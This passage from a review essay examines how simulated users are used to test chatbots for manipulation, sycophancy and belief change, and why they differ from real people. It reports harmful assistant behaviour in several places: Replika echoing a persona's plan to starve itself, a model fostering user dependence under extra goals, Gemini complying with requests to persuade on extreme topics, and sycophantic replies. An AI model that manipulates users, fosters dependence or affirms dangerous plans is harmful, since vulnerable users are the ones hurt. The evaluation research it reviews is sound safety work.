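In *CogManip*, GPT-4o both plays the user and judges the conversations. Its manipulation scores correlated at 0.459 with those of human annotators, after adjustment for each annotator's scoring habits, so the two sets of scores share only about a fifth of their variation. GPT-4o also rated how well the simulated user resisted, and more manipulation went with less resistance (a correlation of −0.89).

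The human studies by Akbulut and colleagues and in *The Hidden Puppet Master* found no such dependable link between manipulation and its success. The design of *CogManip* could explain its stronger result. The same judge assigned both scores after reading the assistant's private reasoning, and the simulated user was told to waver when the assistant targeted a weakness. The correlation also uses 65 averages, one for each assistant in each type of scenario, which hide the variation between individual conversations. *CogManip* lists as a limitation that simulated users may lack the unpredictable emotions, irrationality and resistance of real people.

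For *BeliefShift*, three annotators labelled the user's beliefs in each history, and their agreement averaged 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is evidence that the labels describe the scripted users accurately. Myakala and colleagues acknowledge that the scripts do not capture how unpredictable real users are, and they recommend adding logs of real conversations.

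The Drift Coherence Score that Myakala and colleagues use has a separate problem. It is supposed to reward a model for resisting changes of belief in sessions without new evidence. It equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the change the model estimates and the change the annotators recorded. Cosine similarity is 1 when both changes point in the same direction, so a model that correctly detects a change gets the worst score, 0. If the annotators recorded no change, every model gets 1, even one that estimates a large change. This formula may have created part of the trade-off they report between following real changes of belief and resisting drift.

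### What an assistant is willing to do

These objections mostly concern effects on the user, so simulated runs are easier to defend as tests of how the chatbot behaves. In one conversation, a persona with an eating disorder said it planned to eat nothing the next day, and Replika promised its support. That reply is dangerous whether a person or a program wrote the message.

Such tests can show developers where an assistant fails. Replika gave harmful replies in 62.5% of exchanges about compensating for eating, but in none about active suicidal thoughts. Most of its harmful replies supported and echoed the user. When a persona announced a risky plan and Replika replied this way, 71.8% of the replies were harmful. Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.ai and classified 35.7% of its replies as harmful, so the problem was not specific to one app.

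In TSJ, all six assistants scored lower on intimacy boundaries with the moderately vulnerable adolescent than with either the more or the less vulnerable one. Shen and colleagues suggest that open distress triggers an assistant's safeguards while gradual testing of its boundaries does not. A test with only obvious distress would miss this failure. Developers can examine the transcripts and correct the behaviour without first exposing teenagers to it.

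Simulation can also show how a model's behavior changes with its instructions. *CogManip* gave DeepSeek-V3.2 extra goals, such as increasing the user's dependence, and its score for fostering dependence rose by 0.70 points on the ten-point scale. Instructions to respect the user's autonomy lowered the score by 1.41 points. GPT-5.4 changed much less under either instruction.

Researchers can test a model's willingness to manipulate without measuring whether anyone changes their mind. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade on harmful topics such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

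It is harder to estimate how often an assistant misbehaves with real users. Juneja and Lomidze chose high-risk scenarios, so their 15.2% rate of harmful replies is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary Replika users. An assistant's replies also depend on what the user writes. By day 20 of a simulated month, the assistant is responding to a history the simulator helped create, and any unrealistic behaviour in that history can affect its replies.

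A chatbot can also have a harmful effect without behaving badly. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots left people sadder when the week's chats ended, but a judge looking for threats or deception could read a transcript and find nothing wrong.

### What developers measure

Google DeepMind uses human participants to test its models for manipulation. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four domains of severe risk, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The manipulation threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the human experiments by Akbulut and colleagues as the foundation for its manipulation tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments cover public policy, finance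 and health in the US, the UK and India, but they measure the effect of a single conversation.

OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance in an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, or safety report. Language models grade whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment. OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, also reports how the model responds to difficult requests taken from real use and from human testers trying to provoke failures.

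Neither DeepMind's single conversations nor OpenAI's graded replies show how weeks of use affect a person. A four-week human trial could show this, but it would be hard to fit into the release schedule. The two ChatGPT versions OpenAI compared in its addendum came out only seven weeks apart.

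## Conversations in which people and simulators face the same assistant

A single conversation can show some of the ways simulated users differ from people. Researchers can have both talk to the same assistant, or have a simulator continue a conversation that a person began. Six studies have done this for general chat, customer service, sales, tutoring and writing. They test how simulated users talk and judge, which any longer simulation relies on, but none compares people with simulators across sessions or measures a change in belief, trust or dependence.

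Most of the evidence suggests that simulated users are too agreeable. They praise the assistant, cooperate when it makes mistakes and keep talking when people would leave. Some of the newest simulators also disagree with the assistant more often than people do, but for different reasons.

### 530 people and their twins

The most detailed comparison is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also led the UK trial of warm and cold chatbots. In 2023, 1,500 people rated chatbot answers and described their values and how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned for a session of about 52 minutes.

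Each participant talked to four assistants side by side without knowing which was which. One was an unaltered Llama model from Meta. The researchers had trained a second on the pooled ratings from 2023, and a third on the same ratings with an added component for each person's own preferences. The fourth had a written description of the user in its instructions. Participants held a round of conversations on each of four subjects: anything they liked, something important to them, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. After each round they ranked the assistants.

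Every participant also had a digital twin, which was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, prompted with the person's demographics, values and wishes for AI. In one condition, the twin read the person's four conversations and then ranked the assistants. In a harder condition, it received only the topic, held four conversations of its own and then ranked the assistants.

As a group, the twins ranked the assistants almost exactly as people did. Kirk and colleagues estimated how strongly each group preferred each assistant, and the estimates for twins and people correlated at 0.99 when the twins read and 0.98 when they talked. The twins that talked ranked the assistants in the same order as people, but those that read swapped the top two, which the participants' own rankings did not clearly separate. These correlations are less impressive than they look because they are based on only four assistants.

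Agreement with individuals was much weaker. The researchers measured it with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Tau is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs, which is six for four assistants. If a person ranks the assistants A, B, C, D and the twin ranks them A, C, B, D, they disagree only about B and C, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random guesses average 0.

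| Compared with the person's ranking | Mean tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | About 61% | 40.1% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | About 56% | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | About 79% | 68.8% |
| Random guess | 0 | 50% | 25% |

A rule that uses no information about individuals might predict people's favourites as well as the twins that talked. After the first answer, people chose the individually trained model as their favourite 31.8% of the time, so a program that always guessed that model would have been right about as often at that stage as these twins were after a whole conversation.

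The human ceiling of 0.57 comes from comparing each participant's ranking with their 0–100 ratings from the same round, so it shows how consistently people answer two forms of one question. It does not show how they would rank the assistants after a second set of conversations. A person might ask about something else the second time, get worse answers from an assistant they had favoured, and change the ranking. The ceiling suits the twins that read the person's conversations, but it may be too high for the twins that held their own.

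### Why the group ranking comes out right

Averaging over 1,855 rankings removes many of the errors that twins make about individuals and leaves the preferences the twins share. GPT-4o's general preferences among answers were close to people's. Both favored longer and more specific answers, as well as flattering ones.

A simulator that always chose the longer answer would have ranked the assistants as people did, with the top two tied. First answers averaged about 355 characters from the two trained models, 306 from the unaltered model and 262 from the model with a description of the user. How far each assistant manipulates its users may not depend on such a simple cue, so a simulator that ranks assistants correctly by preference could still fail to rank them correctly by manipulation.

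The order of the assistants also strongly influenced the twins' rankings. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first assistant best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, while people's choices stayed close to 25% for every position. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order in each round, so this bias made individual twins less accurate but largely cancelled out in the group ranking. A developer who always showed the current version first and the new one second could get the wrong result no matter how many simulated users took part.

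### Praise, warmth and repetition

A judge model scored the user's side of each conversation from 1 to 10. People averaged 1.18 for sycophancy (excessive praise, unwarranted agreement or seeking validation), and simulated users averaged 3.41. About 90% of the human sycophancy scores were 1. People averaged 2.22 for relationship-seeking (treating the assistant as a social companion), and simulated users averaged 4.43. The simulated users volunteered more about themselves and often repeated phrases from their personas. The gap was widest for how natural the writing looked, with people scoring 7.28 and simulated users 2.27.

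This sociability could mislead anyone testing a companion app. The simulated users sought a relationship from their first message, before the assistant had said anything, so a tester who took such behaviour as a sign of attachment would conclude that every simulated user was attached on the first day.

People were somewhat more likely to rank an assistant first if it sought a relationship with them. Each extra point on the ten-point scale raised the odds by about 12%, after accounting for length and other traits. For simulated users, each extra point lowered the odds by about 4%. Simulated users may therefore fail to identify a warm assistant as the one people would prefer.

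The same assistant models also gave replies that were 0.41 points more sycophantic and 1.25 points more opinionated with simulated users than with people. An assistant's rate of misconduct in simulated runs may therefore differ from its rate with real users, even in ordinary scenarios.

The simulated conversations also varied less than people's. When asked, as people were, to raise something controversial, GPT-4o tended towards general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or British immigration. Kirk and colleagues converted each user's messages into numerical vectors and measured the distances between users. People were much further apart than simulated users on every subject, and the difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing. A test with hundreds of simulated users could therefore cover only a few of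 the ways people talk about distress, and miss an assistant's failures in the rest.

### How the user and the assistant affect each other

Over a conversation, flattery from one side might encourage flattery from the other. Kirk and colleagues looked for this with a cross-lagged analysis, which works in three steps:

1. The judge model scores each message separately for the trait, such as sycophancy.
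2. A regression predicts the user's score at one turn from the assistant's score at the previous turn, while accounting for the user's own previous score. Without this adjustment, someone who flatters at every turn would seem to be responding to the assistant.
3. Another regression does the same for the assistant's score, using the user's previous message.

When one party's message has more of the trait, the other's next message tends to have more of it if the coefficient is positive and less if it is negative.

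| Trait and direction | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, assistant to user | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| Sycophancy, user to assistant | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Relationship-seeking, assistant to user | +0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| Relationship-seeking, user to assistant | +0.139 | −0.084 |

People and assistants reinforced each other's sycophancy. Simulated users responded to the assistant's sycophancy much as people did, but the assistant became less sycophantic after a simulated user sent a more sycophantic message. For relationship-seeking, simulated users and the assistant did not influence each other the way people and the assistant did. Simulated users began at a high level of relationship-seeking, and their level in each message depended mostly on their own previous messages, whatever the assistant did.

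The coefficients are small, and the analysis does not prove causation. The subject of the conversation could raise both scores. For example, when someone shares good news, the assistant may congratulate them and they may thank it warmly. The difference between people and simulators still matters for manipulation tests because, if mutual flattery helps an assistant strengthen a false belief, that process could stop in a simulated conversation when it would continue with a real person. An excessively agreeable simulator would then make the assistant look safer than it is.

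### Customers who make the assistant's job easier

Outcomes in customer service are more objective, because a program can check whether the assistant made the right booking or refund. *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer service assistants, normally has a language model play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant throughout.

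The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. With most general-purpose simulators it completed more, up to 77.8%. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered a request for details with only a name and postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, given the same task, replied in full sentences with thanks and finished in three. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49% of its messages, and people in 15% of theirs.

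Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into a score from 0 to 100. Four compare how simulators and people behave in conversation, one compares the assistant's success rates with each, and one compares their ratings of the assistant. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Some of the behaviour measures are crude. For instance, a program searches for phrases that express frustration without checking whether the assistant has made a mistake.

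When GPT-5.1 read the human conversations and filled in the same survey as the participants, it rated the assistant as more humanlike than they did, by 55% of the scale. Its answers also indicated more willingness to use the assistant again. A tester who measures trust or attachment with a questionnaire could get inflated answers from a simulator even if the simulated conversation were realistic.

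The size of the error varies between groups of people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks, with about 40 people in most groups. GPT-4o was both the assistant and the simulated customer. They calculated the gap between the assistant's success rates with people and with simulated customers at each level of difficulty, then averaged the gaps. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for white American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black American speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 15.6 points in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India.

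Part of the gap comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times with simulated customers and defined its difficulty by the number of successes. On the hardest tasks, simulated customers never succeeded but American participants did 30.8% of the time, so the researchers reported that simulation underestimates success on those tasks. But a task that succeeds one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Some tasks in the hardest group probably failed all five runs by chance and would have done better if simulated again. This does not explain the difference between dialects, because both groups of participants attempted tasks from the same pool and the researchers compared them with the same simulated results.

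Because of the dialect gap, a simulator checked only against the general population can be much less accurate for one group in a manipulation test. If that group is a small part of the sample, the simulator's average error will not show this.

### Customers who stay

In both customer-service studies, people played a role, and someone paid to return an imaginary air purifier has no reason to give up on the return. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a simulator given the customer's demographic profile wrote the next message, and a judge model classified both this message and the real one.

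Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, such as claiming to be busy or declining, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Simulated customers were almost twice as likely to be weighing the offer (40.1% vs. 21.9%), though they were no more likely to agree to buy. On a scale from 0 for resisting to 4 for deciding to buy, simulated messages scored 0.40 points too high for people who did not buy and 0.09 too high for those who did.

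Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or silent. This cut the overall error by a factor of five but left the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers almost unchanged. Chen concludes that the problem is more than a prompting oversight. But some of that difference would remain even with a perfect simulator. The simulator takes over without being told whether the person will eventually buy, while the real person's next message may already reflect that decision. A simulator that writes what a typical person would say at that point will seem too keen compared with people who later leave and not keen enough compared with people who later buy. The errors followed this pattern after the new instruction.

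The objection does not explain why the original simulator overstated customers' interest overall, or why 75% of simulated customers went on to consider the offer after a sales pitch, compared with only 45% of real ones. A pushy sales agent tested on such simulated customers would seem more effective than it is.

### Disagreement for the wrong reasons

Newer simulators sometimes disagree with the assistant. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Simulators wrote the user's next message, and a judge model checked whether that message pushed back by disputing the assistant's reply or insisting on the user's original position.

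| User | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five simulators pushed back more than people did. Opus and Sonnet responded to the difference between a challenge and an endorsement at least as strongly as people did, though the rows for Claude come from only about 200 conversations. GPT-6 Luna, the simulator Huang studied most closely, did not respond to that difference.

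Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed an opinion, Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time if another model judged the opinion correct and 58.1% of the time if that model judged it incorrect. People pushed back 7.2% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user claimed that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the claim, while Luna argued against it even though it was supposed to hold that belief.

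A simulator like this would be a poor test of whether an assistant reinforces false beliefs. A person who is told their mistaken idea is right will usually keep believing it, but the simulated user may correct both the assistant and itself, which would make the assistant seem less harmful than it is. Experiments that measure belief before and after a conversation can test this more directly.

The result for challenges depends on what counts as pushback. Luna often answered a challenge by saying that the assistant had misread its request, and Huang classified these replies separately. If they all count as pushback, Luna responds to challenges and endorsements about as differently as people do. Correctness still has an influence under either definition. When Huang told Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown, Luna corrected its own supposed opinion less often but still disputed most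 challenges that the judge considered wrong. The main comparison leaves out people who stopped replying, who may have been the most annoyed by the assistant.

### A more favourable result

*SimulatorArena* shows that a detailed profile can bring the length of a simulated user's messages much closer to that of a person's. In this study, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine assistants, either to solve a maths problem or to write a document, and rated the assistants from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations, which another version of GPT-4o rated. In the maths conversations, people wrote about 16 words per message, while GPT-4o wrote about 90 when given little more than the user's task and background. With a profile of how each person interacted, GPT-4o wrote 24.

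The profiles also brought the simulated users' ratings closer to people's. The researchers averaged the ratings in 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one level of maths difficulty or one type of document. The rank correlation between the human and simulated averages rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. Since simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human study, *SimulatorArena* presents it as a practical alternative.

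These correlations describe averages. For single conversations, the same simulators' correlations were only 0.36 for maths and 0.33 for documents. *PRISM-X* also found better agreement on groups than on individuals.

The simulators also had information that a developer would rarely have, because the researchers extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulator was about to imitate. A profile could therefore include how the person had responded to corrections in that conversation or how well they had understood the maths. No such record exists for someone who has not yet used the assistant. The test would be fairer if the profiles came from earlier chats.

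In the document task, seven of the nine assistants received similar average ratings from people, between 8.45 and 8.82, and two small Phi-3 models scored lower. The simulated and human averages for all nine had an ordinary correlation of 0.93, but a couple of poor performers can raise that figure. The rank correlation, which depends only on the assistants' order, was 0.37. The simulator could identify a clearly worse assistant but was unreliable at ordering the rest.

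The profiles that made messages most similar to people's did not always produce the best agreement on ratings, so a tester can't choose a simulator by how human its messages sound.

### Training for helpfulness, and the age of GPT-4o

The usual explanation for agreeable simulators is that developers train language models to be assistants. *SimulatorArena* attributes the simulators' long, polite messages to this training. Chen adds that the training rewards a model for staying engaged and that the data contains few examples of people stalling or disappearing.

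The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it by changing only a model's training. Zhou and colleagues included four models trained to imitate users or write more like people, and none came close to the human score. The assistant succeeded less often with these models than with people, which the researchers attributed to the models' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions. Other simulators trained on human data may do better.

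The design of a test can also make simulated users more patient. Chen points out that the simulated customer in *τ-bench* ends the conversation only when its goal is met. In *PRISM-X*, the twins were told to hold a conversation and had nothing else to do. Even a model trained less to be helpful would stay if the program had no way for it to leave.

Changing the prompt can correct one habit and make another worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the model then expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Changing the prompt also did not fully fix the problem in the studies by Chen and Huang.

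A developer could reasonably object that GPT-4o is old, and some of the results do depend on its age. The model could not bring up news from after its training, such as the assassination of Charlie Kirk, which participants discussed. Kirk and colleagues also describe their method as relatively naive and do not present it as the limit of what simulation can do. They have released the human and simulated data together, so others can build new twins of the same people and see whether tau rises above 0.11.

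Other comparisons suggest that newer models simulate people only modestly better. On the 100-point score used by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o reached 71.2, GPT-5 72.4 and GPT-5.1 73.5, all far below the 92.7 for people. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is older than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, scored higher than both, at 74.7. Outside OpenAI's models, greater general ability did not reliably make a better simulator. GPT-6 Luna is much newer than any of these models, and its tendency to correct the beliefs it is supposed to hold may come from having more knowledge than the people it simulates.

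Replacing an old simulator can also change a test's results even when the assistant stays the same. When Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the assistant but changed the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%.

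## Paired experiments on belief change

A simulated user can write like a person but change its beliefs differently. To test for this, researchers record a person's belief before and after showing them something persuasive, then repeat the procedure with a simulator. Five recent studies make this comparison, using forum comments, arguments with a chatbot, advice from a chatbot with a hidden motive, and the opinions of other people in a network. None of them measures the same belief again in a later session.

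### Three comments and a second rating

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl and colleagues asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They then read three comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, rated the statement again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This gave 1,173 pairs of ratings.

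Six language models each played a digital twin of every participant. The twin's prompt contained the person's demographics, scores on a short personality test, familiarity with the topic, real first rating and the same three comments. The twin then gave its own second rating.

| Model | Average difference between people and twins | Average error for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.02 | 0.64 |
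| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The first column of figures shows directional bias, the tendency of twins to end up more or less supportive than people. After a correction for testing six models, only Llama's bias was statistically significant. GPT-5 Mini had the second-largest individual error but the smallest bias, because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

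Errors also cancelled between topics. Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form. People's support for basic income fell by similar amounts under both wordings, 0.43 points when the statement was in favour and 0.36 when it was against. Support among Gemini's twins fell by 0.54 points when the statement was in favour but by only 0.05 when it was against. A developer who measured belief with one wording could mistake the twins' reaction to that wording for an effect of the assistant.

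The individual errors are hard to judge without a baseline. A twin that always repeated the person's first rating would have an average error equal to the average size of the change in people's ratings, and those ratings often did not change at all. An error of 0.64 is therefore better than this baseline only if people's ratings changed by more than 0.64 points on average.

All six models produced a spread of final opinions that differed from people's. Most gave too many neutral ratings and too few extreme ones. The twins also changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by one point, while people who changed tended to move further.

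The twins' rankings of the comments were unrelated to those of their human counterparts, with an average Kendall's tau between −0.04 and 0.02 for each model. This is partly because each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person it was simulating. People disagreed about which comments were convincing, so no single ranking could have matched many of them.

### The starting view and the persona

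When the twins had to guess the person's first rating from the persona, all six models produced the wrong spread of first ratings, again with too few extreme ones. Their second ratings were then significantly biased too.

This second failure shows that a tester can't rely on demographics and personality to supply a realistic starting belief. It doesn't show that the models updated badly. If a person starts at 2 and the comments move them down to 1, a twin that starts at 0 and makes the same change ends at −1. In a manipulation test, the simplest remedy is to ask real people what they believe and give each simulated user one of their answers. Pohl and colleagues warn that even this may not be enough in a simulation with many rounds, since each round starts from the previous round's simulated opinions.

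The persona had little effect on the average difference between twins and people, even when the twin had the person's real starting view. When the researchers removed the demographics, the personality scores or both for three of the models, the difference did not change consistently. With both removed, it rose from 0.055 to 0.073 for Qwen and fell from 0.011 to −0.005 for GPT-5 Mini. These averages are a weak test of whether personas help predict individuals, since a persona could improve many individual predictions without changing the average.

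A separate analysis gives a better reason to doubt the persona. Among the human participants, almost no demographic or personality trait predicted how far someone's opinion moved. But agreeableness predicted it in the twins simulated by Claude and Qwen, and ethnicity and education predicted it in those simulated by GPT-5.2. A developer who used such twins to find vulnerable groups might wrongly conclude that agreeable people need extra protection, when the difference came from the simulator.

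Pohl and colleagues also tested whether training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it a worse simulator. They compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 saved at successive stages of this training and found no general trend in accuracy. The test covered only one model family and concerned belief ratings, so the training could still explain why simulated users are so polite in conversation.

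### A rating after every message

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief again after every message. This shows when the belief moved, which ratings taken only before and after an argument cannot do. Their framework, PersuasionTrace, collects these ratings and compares them with those of simulated users.

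The human data come from 255 conversations between US participants and GPT-5, most with a fixed length of four turns. Participants first rated a statement from 0 to 100. GPT-5, which was allowed to lie, then argued for the statement if the rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. People changed their ratings more in these conversations than in a control group of only nine people, who rated one statement and talked about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The control group matters because GPT-5 always pushed people away from their starting side, and regression to the mean would also tend to move ratings in that direction.

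To look for patterns over time, the researchers took 84 conversations about one statement, that social media are making people stupid. A clustering algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by the course of their ratings:

- Forty-four people barely moved. They ended an average of about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side.
- Forty people moved a long way early on, then went part of the way back. They ended about 44 points closer.

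The average for all 84 is about 23 points, which is not typical of either group. Because the change peaks early, someone who measured belief only after the second message might overestimate how much of the change would remain at the end of the conversation.

The two groups may not be two kinds of people, because the researchers set the algorithm to find two clusters and it would have returned two even if people varied continuously. Those who started with stronger agreement were more likely to be in the group that moved. Fifty-four of the 84 started at 65 or above, so GPT-5 was usually arguing against the statement, and someone at 95 has more room to fall than someone at 55. Moore and colleagues describe their findings about people as provisional and note that repeated questions may affect the answers.

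### A simulated user with a network of beliefs

Moore and colleagues then built a simulator that keeps the user's beliefs outside the language model, in a Bayesian network. The network links statements and gives each a probability, so a change in one belief changes the others. For example, someone who becomes more confident that short videos reduce attention spans should also become more confident that social media are making people stupid. The researchers built networks for 27 debate statements, averaging about three and a half supporting beliefs each.

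After each message from the persuader, the simulator goes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It estimates how strongly each claim supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it bears on, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A formula updates the network. Each claim raises or lowers the odds of the beliefs it bears on, and the change spreads to the main statement.
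3. The language model writes the user's reply from the updated beliefs, the claims and the conversation so far.

The second step has no language model in it. For each claim and each belief it targets, the program calculates

f = (φ / 3) × r and u = 2(p − 0.5).

Here φ is the strength of the claim's rhetoric for this user, r is the claim's relevance to the belief, and p is its support for the persuader's side. Both r and p range from 0 to 1. The program multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + f × u when u is positive and divides them by 1 + f × |u| when u is negative.

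Suppose a user thinks it 60% likely that short videos reduce attention spans, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The persuader makes a claim with f = 0.5 and p = 0.9, so u is 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.4. The odds rise to 2.1 to 1, or a probability of 68%. Suppose the user would also give the main statement an 80% chance if this supporting belief is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Their belief in the main statement then rises from 60% to 64%.

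Each simulated user responds to only one of the three kinds of rhetoric, so an emotional story may affect one user but not another. This is a crude way to make users differ, but it doesn't depend on a language model's assumptions about age or personality.

However, language models supplied the networks. Gemini 3 Flash proposed the supporting beliefs and the links between them, and a version of Llama 3.1 estimated how likely each combination of beliefs was. The networks therefore may not reflect how any particular person's opinions fit together.

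The formula also cannot directly reproduce the second human pattern, because it has no term for second thoughts or forgetting. The simulated belief can move back towards its starting point only if a later message contains claims that the program counts against the persuader's side.

### When repetition works as well as argument

Moore and colleagues compared this Bayesian target with two ordinary simulators. One was a language model instructed to play the user. The other's prompt also described the belief network but gave no formula for updating it. Both received the user's starting belief. All three ran with the language models' reasoning mode off, which may have disadvantaged the ordinary simulators.

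| Test | Bayesian target | Ordinary simulator | Ordinary simulator with network in prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, scored by GPT-5.4 (0–100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error against people with similar starting beliefs | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Gap between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | Not tested |
| Extra movement from bare repetition | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | Not tested |

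The last row compares GPT-5 with a persuader designed to give no reasons. At every turn, this persuader sent one sentence calling the statement true or false. The figure is how much further it moved simulated users than GPT-5's arguments did, on a scale where 1 is the full range of belief. It moved both ordinary simulators further than GPT-5 did. In one case, a simulated user began with 2.7% support for a government's right to censor the internet and ended at 3.0% after GPT-5's arguments, but at 92% after the one-sentence persuader's messages.

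The ordinary simulators also responded unevenly to the two sides of an issue. When one started with 1% support for restoring felons' right to vote and the persuader argued for it, its support rose to 93%. When it started at 99% and the persuader argued against, its support did not change. A developer comparing two assistants with different political leanings could mistake this unevenness for a difference in how persuasive the assistants are.

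The choice of simulator even changed how the persuaders ranked. Moore and colleagues tested five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, alongside the empty persuader. The empty persuader came second of six with the ordinary simulator, first with the simulator that had the network in its prompt, and last with the Bayesian target. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive with the Bayesian target than with the other two. In *PRISM-X*, by contrast, the twins ranked assistants much as people did, but the ranking was by preference.

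No people faced the empty persuader or all five leading models, so the correct order of persuasiveness is unknown. People would presumably find the five leading models more persuasive than a sentence repeated four times. Any developer can check whether a simulator produces that result before trusting it, because a simulator that doesn't could reward an assistant for nagging.

Passing the check is weaker evidence for the Bayesian target than it may seem. The formula weights a claim by its rhetoric and relevance, so a bare assertion should have little effect by design. It also treats claims for and against in much the same way. These two tests therefore show that the simulator follows its rules, while the first two rows of the table bear more directly on whether those rules resemble how people change their beliefs.

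### How human the Bayesian target is

The gap in human-likeness scores, 81 against 65, is less persuasive than it looks. GPT-5.4 read each conversation with its ratings and judged how human it seemed, but no people did the same. A smaller model from the same family wrote the Bayesian target's replies. The human sample is also unclear, since the researchers describe drawing 50 conversations from a group they list as having only 32. The judge, which scored real people at 80, measures how typical a conversation looks to a language model, and that may not reflect how people's beliefs change.

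The second test compares the simulators with human outcomes and doesn't use a judge. The researchers started each simulator from the beliefs that 84 people had reported before their conversations and ran it three times per person. They compared its final beliefs, and the changes in its supporting beliefs, with those of people who had started from similar positions. The Bayesian target's average error was 0.143, against 0.145 for both ordinary simulators. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot signal, not a decisive difference. All 84 people discussed the same statement, so the test also can't show how the networks for the other 26 statements perform.

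All three simulators had smaller errors than the human comparison, which used one person's outcome to predict another's. This doesn't mean the simulators model people better than other people do, because the test favors predictions near the average. If final ratings follow a bell curve, always predicting the average gives an error about 29% smaller than using a randomly chosen person's rating. A simulator can therefore do well on the test without reproducing the people who barely move or those who move a great deal.

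The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust how an ordinary simulator responds to persuasion, but little evidence that the Bayesian target predicts people better. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to test people and simulators with the same persuaders, including the empty one, on many statements.

### The arguments that persuade people

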